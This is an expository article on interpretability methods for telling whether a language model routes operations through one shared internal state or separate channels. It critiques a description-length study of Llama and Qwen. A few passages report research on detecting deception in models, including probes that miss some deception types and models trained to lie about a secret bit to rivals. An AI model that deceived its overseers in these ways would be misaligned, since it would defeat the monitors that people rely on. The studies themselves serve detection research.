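# Testing whether a language model routes different operations through one shared internal interface

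## Shared interfaces, local channels and the tests that compare them

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The model can use a single piece of information in the text for many tasks, here called *operations*. If a prompt states that a box holds four coins, the model can report the number, double it, compare it with the number in another box, or verify a claim about it. It could give the same correct answers by holding the number in one internal state that every operation reads or by keeping a separate copy for each operation.

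Distinguishing a shared interface from local channels is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers change a model's internal states while it runs and record which answers change.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which process a prompt through a stack of layers. At each token position the model carries a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden state:

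$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention module adds its output. The running total is called the *residual stream*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information.

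The stream is shared only in the weak sense that every component has access to it. It has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many separate messages. Two operations can read along different directions (each a fixed weighted sum of the entries) without using any of the same information. Nothing in the stream makes individual entries meaningful units, so a researcher cannot find the messages by checking entries one by one.

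### Four ways to organise the same information

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish four organisations in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. Suppose a prefix, the text before any request, has put the number 4 into the hidden state.

With a *shared interface*, all the operations read the 4 from one internal state, whose contents don't depend on which operation comes next. With *local channels*, each operation has its own state or route, so "double" can work perfectly even when the state that serves "compare" holds something other than 4. A *gated mixture* has both shared and local components, and a gate that sends each operation through one or the other. With *distributed components*, several parts jointly encode the number. One might encode whether it is even and another its approximate size, and an operation would need to combine them.

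The hardest distinction to draw is between distributed components and a shared interface, because several parts that every operation always reads together could pass for one large state. But the distributed organisation has no bottleneck, meaning no single compact part that carries the whole message. Ma and colleagues compare the four organisations by how economically each predicts a model's answers.

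A shared interface would let engineers read, correct or monitor a piece of information in one place. With local channels, an edit could correct the model's answer to a direct question but leave the old fact in place when someone asks the model to verify a statement. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) raise this possibility in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* for both editing and unlearning (the deliberate removal of knowledge), but they infer it from their experiments and did not measure it.

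With existing editing methods, a successful edit at one site can also miss other uses of the same fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied ROME and MEMIT, two methods that change a fact by rewriting MLP weights. They trained a single mask that switches off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. On edits not used in training, the mask made the models prefer the original fact again in 68% to 82% of cases, so the edits had suppressed the old facts without erasing them. Edits made in one language also often fail to carry over to others. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) traces this to edits that barely move the representation in the other language, or move it in a different direction from the one a native edit would need. Neither result shows that each operation has its own channel.

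Monitoring raises a similar worry, that a single detector may miss some types of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the best single detector improved on a baseline by 0.032 AUC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors matched in hindsight to the type of deception improved on the same baseline by 0.108. Local channels could explain this gap, but the types of deception may also be different phenomena.

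### Ablation, transplantation and path blocking

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an uninformative value, such as its average over many prompts. The researcher then checks which operations the model performs worse.

*Transplantation*, which most of the literature calls activation patching, replaces a state in the model's run on a base prompt with an informative state saved from its run on a donor prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the donor and "The Colosseum is in" as the base. If the base run then ends in "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component whose state was replaced matters for recalling where a landmark is.

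One formula measures the effect of both interventions:

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

The first term is a score $M$ for the model's normal output on prompt $x$. The second is the same score after the researcher replaces the activations of component $S$ with $\tilde h$, which may be zero, an average or a donor's state. $M$ is often the difference between the model's raw scores for two candidate answers.

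*Path blocking* is narrower because it replaces only what flows along one connection, so other parts of the network still receive the original state. If a transplant raises an answer's score by 10 points, but by only 4 when the researcher blocks a certain path, that path's *mediated fraction* is 0.6. The method is useful for studying sharing because it can test the link from one state to each operation separately.

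The details of an intervention affect what it appears to show. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the score or the way the prompt is corrupted could change the interpretation. The depth of the intervention also matters. In *Look Before You Leap* (2023), researchers used prompts that paired a text with a question about it, and transplanted the whole residual stream of Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, from a donor prompt into a base prompt. Before layer 13, the transplant changed nothing. At intermediate depths, the model answered the donor's question about the base prompt's text. After layer 27, it mostly gave the donor's answer. A late transplant therefore copies a finished answer, which is poor evidence for a state that several operations could still read.

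Researchers may also choose a site that worked only by chance. The standard protection is to choose sites on one set of data and test them on another. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) selected its transplantation sites on 128 calibration questions, fixed one layer for each of two token positions, and then ran the test on 512 questions from a different benchmark. New questions can still call for the same operations, so a claim about a shared interface also needs a test on a *held-out operation*, one that played no part in finding or fitting the proposed interface. A state fitted to "double" and "add three" might summarize only those two operations. That explanation becomes much less likely if the state also predicts the answers to "subtract one".

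### Why a probe is not enough

It takes less work to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from the hidden state. If a probe recovers the number 4 from a layer, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. As Barez and colleagues explain, the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may ignore the information, and a sufficiently flexible probe may compute the property itself. A common control subtracts the accuracy that the same probe reaches on randomly assigned labels. This guards against an overly powerful probe, but it does not show whether the model uses the information.

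In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's answers. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a hidden state as a sum of features from a large dictionary, and ranked the features both by their alignment with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Ablating features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Over five repeats with different random seeds, the difference was smaller, with 10.5% of answers flipped by features high in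 both rankings and 5.9% by probe-only features, so the probe-only features still had a weak effect.

A readout can also shift without changing the model's answer. In an experiment from *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), transplanting the output of one attention module shifted a decoded readout towards the donor's language, but switched the answer to the predicted one in only 1 of 80 pairs. Transplanting the residual stream at the same layer switched it in 29 of the 80. The attention transplant pushed the donor's answer up about a seventh as far as the residual-stream transplant did, which was rarely enough to overtake the original answer.

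Probes can also miss information that affects a model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, transplanting states flipped predictions even though probes recovered little information about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from certain states, but transplanting those states no longer affected the prediction.

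Researchers can turn a probe into a causal test by deleting the direction it found and measuring how much the model's performance drops, a procedure known as amnesic probing. A drop is evidence that the model uses that direction, but the lack of one is harder to interpret because the model may have relied on a second copy of the information elsewhere. Showing that "double" depends on a state also doesn't establish that the interface is shared, since "add three" may depend on a different state.

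### Two networks that store a number

A network with a shared interface can produce the same outputs as one with local channels. Consider two very small networks in which a prefix stores a number $x$ and the operations are "double" and "add three". Network A has a shared interface, a single unit $a = x$, from which it computes both $2a$ and $a + 3$. Network B has local channels, two units $b_1 = b_2 = x$. Its "double" reads only the first and computes $2b_1$, and its "add three" reads only the second and computes $b_2 + 3$.

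The base run stores 4 and the donor run stores 7. The table gives the answers to "double" and "add three", in that order. In Network B, the one-unit interventions act on $b_1$.

| Intervention on the base run | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 7 | 8, 7 |
| Copy the whole layer from the donor | 14, 10 | 14, 10 |
| Set the whole layer to zero | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Copy one unit from the donor | 14, 10 | 14, 7 |
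| Set one unit to zero | 0, 3 | 0, 7 |

Copying the whole layer replaces both of Network B's copies, so both operations use the donor's value, just as they do in Network A. Only an intervention on a single unit shows that Network B's operations read separate copies, because it changes the output of "double" to 14 while "add three" stays at 7.

Two organisations are *observationally equivalent* under a set of tests if every test in the set gives the same result for both. The term means little unless the set is specified. Networks A and B are equivalent under ordinary prompts, whole-layer transplantation and whole-layer ablation, but single-unit transplantation gives different results for the two.

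Predicting behaviour does not distinguish the two networks either. Suppose a researcher records the layer on many prompts and looks for a compact code $c$ that predicts the answers. In Network A, $c = a$ works. In Network B, $c = b_1$ works for both operations, because $b_2$ always has the same value. For the held-out operation "subtract one", the code predicts $c - 1$, which is 3 on the base prompt. This is correct in both networks, whether Network B's "subtract one" reads the first copy, the second, or a third made for the purpose. Success on the held-out operation rules out a code tailored to the two original operations, but it does not show whether the operations read the same copy. A separate code for each operation would predict no better and take longer to describe, so a researcher who preferred shorter descriptions would choose the wrong organisation for Network B.

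More data of the same kind would not help, because natural activations in Network B all lie on the line $b_1 = b_2$. If the stored numbers have variance $\sigma^2$, the activations have variance $2\sigma^2$ along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. They have zero variance along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction that separates the copies, so a method that searches natural activations for variation will find none in that direction.

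A researcher also could not tell from the activations whether that direction matters. If Network B were rewired so that both operations read the average of the two units, the recorded activations would stay the same, but the operations would now share an interface. Copying one unit from the donor would then raise the average to 5.5 and give outputs of 11 and 8.5. Trained networks are unlikely to keep copies as exact as Network B's. Small differences between the copies would give a researcher some evidence, though the closer the copies are, the less evidence there would be.

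Makelov and colleagues call a part of the activation space *dormant* if swapping its value between natural inputs leaves the output more or less unchanged, while some other value would change it substantially. The separating direction in Network B is dormant because it is zero on every prompt, and pushing it away from zero moves the two answers in opposite directions. This also explains why the whole-layer test fails. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, transplanting a whole state leaves the dormant part as it was, since donor and base have the same value there.

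The single-unit transplant succeeds because it creates the state $(7, 4)$, which is a drawback because no prompt produces that state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for most shapes that natural activations can take, copying individual coordinates will eventually produce states outside the natural range. They call these departures harmless when they have no effect on behaviour, and pernicious when they activate hidden pathways or cause behaviour that the network would not otherwise show. Which label applies depends on the claim being tested. The state $(7, 4)$ is good evidence about which unit each operation reads, but it doesn't show what Network B does on an ordinary prompt.

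Partial transplants can also give misleading results. Makelov and colleagues built a network with hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ whose output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output normally depends only on the third unit, because the second is always zero and the first has no connection to the output. With 4 in the base and 7 in the donor, copying along the direction that weights the first two units equally gives the state $(5.5, 1.5, 4)$ and an output of 7. The transplant appears to succeed completely because the output matches the donor's, but the third unit, which normally determines the output, still holds 4.

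They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences where it has to choose between two names. Copying one direction within an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the entire layer slightly strengthened it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes a dispute over how often this happens in practice. Comparison with the whole layer is still a useful check. Network B passes it because copying $b_1$ moves "double" from 8 to 14, just as copying both units does.

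The two copies that always agree have a close parallel in language models. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models on a game in which they should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally prompts, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe fitted there could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to rivals every time, a probe fitted on ally prompts scored 0.006 AUC for truth on rival prompts, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt, and on more examples, scored 1.000. Adding data in which the true bit and the prescribed answer differ solved the problem. No such data exist for Network B, because no prompt makes its copies differ.

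Although ordinary use never reveals the wiring, it matters when someone edits the network. Suppose an engineer wants the network to treat this prefix as storing 7, and changes the weights that feed $b_1$. In Network B, the state $(7, 4)$ now arises every time that prefix appears. "Double" returns 14, but "add three" still returns 7 instead of 10, so an engineer who checks only "double" will conclude that the edit worked.

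## Predicting answers to later operations: four candidate organisations compared

Ma and colleagues tried to tell the four organisations apart in real language models by comparing how compactly each one encodes a model's answers. They saved a model's hidden state before choosing an operation and recorded how the model then answered many different operations. They then fitted one small network per organisation to predict those answers from the saved state. In both of the models they studied in detail, the network with a single shared code gave the shortest encoding. But several of the published numbers are inconsistent with one another, which makes it hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the data and how much from the scoring rule.

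### Forked futures and the future signature

A generator draws a structured state, such as the contents of a few memory registers, and writes a text prefix that describes it. The researchers run the language model on this prefix and save the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token position. They pick an operation only after saving $h$, then append it to the prefix and record the answer. They repeat this with many operations on the same prefix, a design they call *forked futures*.

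If the prompt named the operation before the state was saved, the state might already be specialised for that operation. For example, a state formed after the words "is it true that" might hold only what verification needs. In the models tested here, later tokens cannot alter the hidden states at earlier positions, so the main risk is that the prefix's wording reveals the next operation. Using the same prefix for every branch removes that clue.

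For an operation $k$, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$:

$$\sigma_k(h) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{1:t}, k)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the prefix and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The *future signature* collects these distributions for every operation in a bank $\mathcal{K}$:

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal{K}}(h) = \{\sigma_k(h) : k \in \mathcal{K}\}$$

Two hidden states count as equivalent if their signatures nearly match.

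The signature distinguishes states that give the same answer to a single question. Suppose one prefix puts 4 in register A and 2 in register B, and another puts 4 in A and 9 in B. The model should answer 4 in both cases when asked for the contents of A. If the operation is "copy B into A, then report A", it should answer 2 for the first prefix and 9 for the second. Ma and colleagues call such a pair a *semantic collision* and include these pairs so that a code that stores only the current answer will fail.

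They also built the opposite control, in which several differently worded prefixes describe the same state and should produce the same signature. A code that tracks wording will treat these prefixes as different. As a further check, they replaced names with random symbols, which cut the accuracy of probes that relied on surface wording from 76–88% to 25–34%.

The idea of defining a state by predictions of the future is older than language models. In *Computational Mechanics*, each *causal state* of a process groups all the pasts that lead to the same prediction of what comes next. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) describes a related approach, representing a system's state as predictions about the outcomes of possible tests. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) treats the actions in such a test as interventions, much like the operations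 a researcher chooses here.

A signature is only as detailed as its bank of operations. If no operation in the bank reads register B, the two prefixes in the example count as equivalent. Adding one operation that reads B separates them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the operations they tested.

### Measuring what a compressed state loses

Each candidate compresses the saved state $h$ and then rebuilds an approximation, $\hat h$. The *distortion* is the average difference between the answers that follow from the original and those that follow from the approximation:

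$$\mathrm{FSD}(h, \hat h) = \mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\mathrm{JS}\left(\sigma_k(h) \,\|\, \sigma_k(\hat h)\right)\right]$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ is the average number of extra nats needed to encode an outcome from $P$ with a code designed for $M$. A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.693 nats, when they have no outcome in common.

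The code can fail on one family of tasks even when the average distortion is low, so Ma and colleagues also report the distortion for the worst family and for the worst few per cent of operations.

### The four candidates

All the candidates are small networks trained outside the language model, whose weights stay fixed. Each has an encoder that turns $h$ into a short code $c$ and a reconstructor that turns $c$ back into $\hat h$.

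*Shared* uses one encoder, $c = E(h)$, which receives no information about the operation. *Local* has separate encoders and reconstructors, $c_k = E_k(h)$ and $\hat h = R_k(c_k)$. *Mixture* has several components and a gate that selects among them based on the state and the operation. *Distributed* rebuilds the state from many components together, with no single component as the bottleneck. In the reported settings, Shared has 1 component, Local 6, Mixture 4 and Distributed 16, and every code in use has 64 entries.

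All four organisations use the same saved states, data order and optimiser settings, so any difference in score should come from the organisation and the penalty the scoring rule applies to it.

### Why reuse should shorten the code

If a predictor assigns probability $p$ to an answer, encoding that answer takes $-\ln p$ nats. An answer with probability 0.9 takes 0.11 nats, and one with probability 0.1 takes 2.30. Better predictions therefore give a shorter encoding, but a large predictor could achieve them by memorising the data, so a fair score must also count the information needed to obtain the predictor.

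*Prequential* coding does this without sending the predictor. Blier and Ollivier (2018) explain it in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* with a sender who has the inputs and answers and a receiver who has only the inputs. Both start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits a first block of answers, and both train their networks on it in exactly the same way. The sender then uses the improved network to encode the next block, and so on. The receiver ends up with the trained network without receiving its weights. If the network learns slowly, the early blocks take more bits to encode.

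In their measurements, sending the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, took 199 kilobits with no model. Sending a network's weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers took more than 8,600 kilobits before any labels were sent. The prequential code took 4.1 kilobits in total.

Ma and colleagues apply the method to future signatures, in 20 blocks. For candidate $A$, the *prequential description length* is

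$$\mathrm{MDL}(A) = L_0(\mathcal{D}_1) + \sum_{b=2}^{20} -\log p_{\hat\eta_{A,<b}}(\Sigma_b \mid h_b, k_b)$$

where $L_0$ is the cost of the first block under an uninformed code and $\hat\eta_{A,<b}$ stands for the candidate's parameters after training on the blocks before $b$. They select the candidate with the smallest total among those whose distortion stays below a threshold $\epsilon_f$ in every task family $f$. The *Sharedness Gain* is Shared's lead over its closest rival:

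$$\mathrm{SG} = \min\{\mathrm{MDL}_{\text{Local}},\ \mathrm{MDL}_{\text{Mixture}},\ \mathrm{MDL}_{\text{Distributed}}\} - \mathrm{MDL}_{\text{Shared}}$$

Suppose that any encoder's loss is one nat higher per answer for its first 100 examples, after which it predicts as well as it ever will. This adds 100 nats in total for Shared and 600 for six separate channels. Over 6,000 answers, the 500-nat difference averages 0.083 nats per answer. Reuse should bring this benefit, but the benefit depends on what the operations have in common. If "compare" needed a completely different part of the hidden state from "double", training on one would not help with the other, and Shared would lose its advantage.

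*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) likewise relates the length of a prequential code to the area under the learning curve for probes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) equates the description length of the learned model with the area between the loss curve and its final level.

The example also shows that the score depends on the size of the dataset. With 60,000 answers, the same 500 nats come to only 0.0083 per answer, so an average per answer shrinks as the dataset grows, even though the encoders learn at the same rate. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that a total instead grows without limit if the answers stay partly unpredictable. The formula above gives a total over thousands of signatures, but the reported values lie between 1 and 2 nats, so they must be averages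 of some kind, probably per signature.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) isolate the extra loss incurred during learning by subtracting $n$ times the final model's test loss from the prequential total for $n$ examples. The same subtraction for Shared and Local would show whether Shared ends with a lower loss than Local or only reaches the same loss with fewer examples.

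### Shared had the shortest code on both models

The detailed experiments used Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba with 28 layers and 1,536 entries in its hidden state. The prompts came from three families: relation worlds, which describe a graph, such as which objects stand to the left of which others; program states, which describe registers; and proof states, which describe premises and rules. Together they supplied 10,600 prefixes for training, 2,280 for validation and 3,020 for testing. All branches from one prefix stayed in the same split so that a test signature could not leak into training through another branch.

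Each family had 16 operations for fitting the candidates and 4 held-out operations. Ma and colleagues also held out unfamiliar sequences of two or three operations, some of the text templates and, in a separate test, one whole family at a time. They chose the layer using validation data and then kept it fixed. The gain was large from about layer 16 to layer 23 and peaked near layer 19. It was smaller in the early layers and near the output, where the model is already preparing a particular answer.

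These are the results on held-out operations:

| Model | Candidate | Description length (nats) | Mean distortion | Worst-family distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| | Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 0.361 |
| | Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| | Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 0.371 |
| Llama-3-8B | Shared | 1.187 | 0.328 | 0.344 |
| | Local | 1.481 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
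| | Mixture | 1.594 | 0.336 | 0.358 |
| | Distributed | 1.863 | 0.339 | 0.362 |

Local was the closest alternative on both models. The Sharedness Gain was 0.216 nats on Qwen (95% interval 0.161 to 0.278) and 0.294 nats on Llama (95% interval 0.208 to 0.391). Ma and colleagues also report a positive gain in a wider check that added Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-3.8B, but they did not run the detailed analyses on those four models.

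The intervals come from resampling whole task families, and there are only three. If only families are resampled, any given family fills all three places in 1 resample out of 27, or 3.7% of the time. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the smallest family gain to the largest. The interval is good evidence that the gain was positive in all three families, but weak evidence about the gain in a fourth family.

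The choice of signature made little difference. On Qwen, the gain was 0.216 nats with the full vocabulary, 0.209 with the 100 most likely tokens, 0.184 with only the tokens that could be answers, and 0.238 with the likelihoods of whole answer sequences. But all four versions use the same scoring rule, so their agreement does not rule out a problem with that rule.

Shared also kept its lead as the tests became harder. The table gives its advantage over Local in nats:

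| Test data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 0.209 | 0.279 |
| Held-out operations | 0.216 | 0.294 |
| Held-out sequences of operations | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Held-out task family | 0.184 | 0.271 |

The held-out families were the only test in which Shared was also clearly more faithful. When trained on two families and tested on the third, Shared had a distortion of 0.372 for relation worlds, 0.389 for program states and 0.401 for proof states, compared with 0.413, 0.427 and 0.448 for Local. The average difference of 0.042 is about twice the 0.02 margin within which Ma and colleagues treat two distortions as equivalent.

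This result is harder to attribute to the scoring rule because distortion includes no penalty for complexity. It is still a result about the fitted encoders, though. A single encoder trained on every operation is fitted to far more data than any one of six channels, and more data usually helps a network on unfamiliar material. Local could therefore do worse on a new family even if the language model itself kept separate copies.

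### How Local encodes an operation it has no channel for

If each operation has its own channel, a held-out operation has none, so Local needs a rule for choosing a channel. Ma and colleagues do not state one. Shared does not have this problem because its encoder does the same thing for every operation.

Local has 6 channels, but each family has 16 training operations, so some operations must share a channel. The channels probably correspond to the six types of operation listed in the supplement (query, compare, verify, execute, invert and compose). "Subtract one" could then use the same channel as "add three", because both are operations to execute. This reading does not account for updating, entailment and chaining, which the main text names but the supplement's list omits.

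The scores show that Local had some usable channel. Its description length rose by 0.091 nats on Qwen and 0.099 on Llama between training and held-out operations, while Shared's rose by 0.084 on both. A candidate with no information, guessing evenly among the 151,936 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, would have needed 11.9 nats per answer.

If the channels do follow operation types, then Local is partly shared. The experiment compares one code for all operations with six codes for six groups of operations. It leaves out an organisation in which every operation has a private channel, which would be the natural reading of "local" and should also be the easiest to detect using held-out operations.

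The held-out operations also add little to the result. About 97% of the gain on Qwen and 95% on Llama was already present on the training operations, for which Local had trained channels. Shared's small loss on the held-out operations is evidence that its code was not tailored to the training operations, but Local's loss was almost as small, so this evidence does little to distinguish the two.

### A distortion of 0.34 is large

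Ma and colleagues describe the result as a shorter code at matched fidelity. The four candidates' mean distortions differ by at most 0.011 on either model, but they are all about 0.34, which is half the maximum.

For scale, suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives them probabilities of 89% and 11%. A reconstruction that swapped these probabilities would have a distortion of 0.347 nats. These figures assume natural logarithms, which Ma and colleagues use for the description lengths. If they measured distortion in bits, the maximum would be 1, and 0.341 would correspond to swapping 83% and 17%, which is still a serious error.

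A milder error can also give a distortion of 0.347. Suppose the original and the reconstruction both give the correct answer a probability of 50%, but spread the remaining 50% over entirely different tokens. The most likely answer is then unchanged. This may be closer to what happened, because Shared reached a task accuracy of about 97% by the end of training. The average distortion cannot distinguish the two cases. A breakdown by signature type would help, but the results tables do not include one.

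"Matched fidelity" means only that the candidates have equal distortion, so all four could still preserve the model's answer distributions poorly. The tables don't give the distortion of a code that ignores the prefix, which would be a helpful reference point. If it were 0.60, all four candidates would have captured a good deal of the state. If it were 0.38, they would have captured little, and the comparison would only show which organisation encodes a small part of the information most compactly.

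Shared and Local differ by 0.216 nats in description length on Qwen but by only 0.002 in distortion, so their final predictions are probably about equally good. If so, most of Shared's gain must come from faster learning or from explicit penalties for complexity. Faster learning could be enough if, with 20 equal blocks, Local trailed by about one nat per signature for a little over four of them. The penalties could also account for much of the gain, and the published settings do not rule this out.

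### The penalties cannot enter at face value

A prequential code already charges for complexity through slow learning. As Donoway and colleagues note, it needs no separate penalty because the sender never transmits the model. Ma and colleagues nevertheless add a cost for each candidate's parameters and a further penalty,

$$\lambda_r r + \lambda_g g$$

where $r$ is the active rank (the number of entries in the code), $g$ is the number of gates, $\lambda_r = 0.02$ and $\lambda_g = 0.05$. A researcher may choose to charge extra for complexity, but the size of the gain then depends partly on the price.

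Distributed has 16 gates in the reported settings, so its gate penalty should be $0.05 \times 16 = 0.80$ nats. Its code is longer than Shared's by 0.689 nats on Qwen and 0.676 on Llama. If that penalty figure is right, Distributed would have had a shorter code than Shared on both models without the penalty.

The rank penalty is even harder to reconcile with the totals. A code with 64 entries should add $0.02 \times 64 = 1.28$ nats, but Shared's total on Llama is only 1.187. On Qwen, the total of 1.292 would leave 0.012 nats for encoding the answers. That is far too little, because standard inequalities between divergences imply that an average distortion of 0.341 adds at least 0.48 nats to the encoding.

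The published totals must therefore include the penalties in rescaled form, perhaps divided by the number of signatures or blocks. Ma and colleagues do not give the scaling factor, so the actual weight of the penalties is unknown.

The comparison with Local depends on how the rank $r$ is counted. If $r$ covers only the code in use, as the term "active rank" suggests, it is 64 for both candidates and the penalty cancels. If $r$ covers all of Local's channels, it is 384, and Local's penalty is 6.4 nats larger than Shared's before any rescaling. Dividing this by the 20 blocks would leave a difference of 0.32 nats, which is more than the gain on either model. Dividing it by thousands of signatures would leave almost no difference. The published description does not settle how to count the rank or rescale the penalty, so the result could be a real saving from reuse or a product of the scoring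 rule.

The separate penalty for parameters must also be very small. On Qwen, Distributed has 2.5 million parameters and Shared has 98,000. The 10,600 training prefixes and 16 operations per family give at most 169,600 signatures. Even if the researchers averaged the penalty over all of these, one nat per parameter would put Distributed more than 14 nats behind Shared. The observed gap is 0.689 nats, so the penalty could be at most about 0.05 nats per parameter, assuming that Distributed does not also predict better than Shared.

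Shared's totals of 1.292 and 1.187 nats may conflict with the answer entropy that Ma and colleagues report, which ranges from about two bits to four (1.39 to 2.77 nats), depending on the family. As Blier and Ollivier explain, no code can have an average length below the entropy that remains once the inputs are known. If the reported entropy is the uncertainty left after the state and operation are given, Shared's totals are impossibly short. If it measures how varied the answers are across the dataset, there is no conflict, because the predictor can use the state and operation to work out which answer to expect.

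### Six full-sized channels do not fit the parameter count

Ma and colleagues give Shared and Local the same number of parameters, 98,000 on Qwen and 262,000 on Llama, and conclude that Shared's advantage is not due to size. But a linear encoder from Qwen's 1,536 entries to a code of 64 has $1{,}536 \times 64 = 98{,}304$ weights, and one for Llama has $4{,}096 \times 64 = 262{,}144$. The stated parameter counts therefore cover only one encoder and no reconstructor.

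Local has six encoders, which at full size would need about 590,000 weights on Qwen and 1.57 million on Llama, six times the stated amounts. Mixture's four components also exceed its budget of 103,000 weights on Qwen. The count for Distributed seems to follow a different convention, at least on Llama, where 16 encoders and 16 reconstructors come to 8.39 million weights, which matches the 8.4 million in the table. The same calculation for Qwen gives 3.1 million, but the table lists 2.5 million.

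There are a few ways to reconcile the figures for Local. The table may count only the channel in use, in which case Local has six times as many parameters as Shared. The channels may be narrower than stated, with about 11 entries each instead of 64, which would fit the budget but give each channel much less capacity than Shared's code. Or the channels may reuse some weights, in which case they are not independent. Ma and colleagues mention variants with adjusted widths for comparisons at equal parameter counts, which supports the narrow-channel explanation, but they also state that every active code has rank 64.

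The gain measures something different under each explanation. If the channels are narrow, Local might need a longer code because they can't hold enough information, even if the language model has no shared interface. If the channels are full-sized, Local would have more to learn from the same data.

### The missing threshold and the sweep of coding weights

The selection rule includes the threshold $\epsilon_f$ so that a short code is not selected if it predicts answers poorly for a difficult family. Ma and colleagues say that they fixed the thresholds in advance, but they report no values, so a reader cannot check whether Shared qualified or how close it came to failing.

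The check would matter because the reported distortions disagree. In the main table, Shared has a worst-family distortion of 0.358 on Qwen. In the supplement, the average for proof states is about 0.395, and a resampled estimate for the worst group centres on the same value, which is higher than even the main table's 95th-percentile distortion of 0.372. Shared would therefore meet a threshold of 0.38 using the main table's worst-family figure but not using the supplement's. The supplementary analysis includes additional families, so its mix of data may differ, but both analyses include proof states.

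The choice of figure also affects the held-out-family result. Ma and colleagues report that leaving out a family raises distortion by about 12% for Shared and 24% for Local. Those percentages match the increases from the worst-family values in the main table (0.358 for Shared and 0.361 for Local) to the proof-state results (0.401 and 0.448). Measured from 0.395 instead, Shared's distortion would rise by only 1.5%. That would be surprisingly small for a family the encoder had never seen, which is a reason to suspect that 0.358 and 0.395 do not describe the same setup.

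Varying $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_g$ would show how far the ranking depends on the penalties. Ma and colleagues recommend this test because Shared could win spuriously if the penalty on Local or Mixture were too high, but they report no numerical results from a sweep of these weights. One panel of a supplementary figure covers a range of ranks and complexities, and they write that Shared stays ahead over a broad region, while the size of the gain changes with the coding penalty. This gives some support for the direction of the result but does not show when Local would overtake Shared.

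They also state that their software stores the prediction cost separately from the parameter cost. Publishing both costs and the penalty in separate columns would settle most of these questions without a new experiment. If Shared had the lowest prediction cost, its advantage would no longer depend on how heavily complexity is penalised.

### A shared code does not require shared routing

Even a clean gain would not show how the language model routes the information. Shared would still predict best on Network B from the previous section, whose operations read separate copies of the number, because a single encoder has to learn how to find the number only once.

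A code with 64 entries has ample room for a handful of registers, so Shared should do well whenever the operations draw on overlapping information, however the model is wired internally. A clear win for Local, despite the penalties applied to it, would have been more informative because it would have suggested that the operations depend on largely different parts of the hidden state. Local did not win clearly in the language models.

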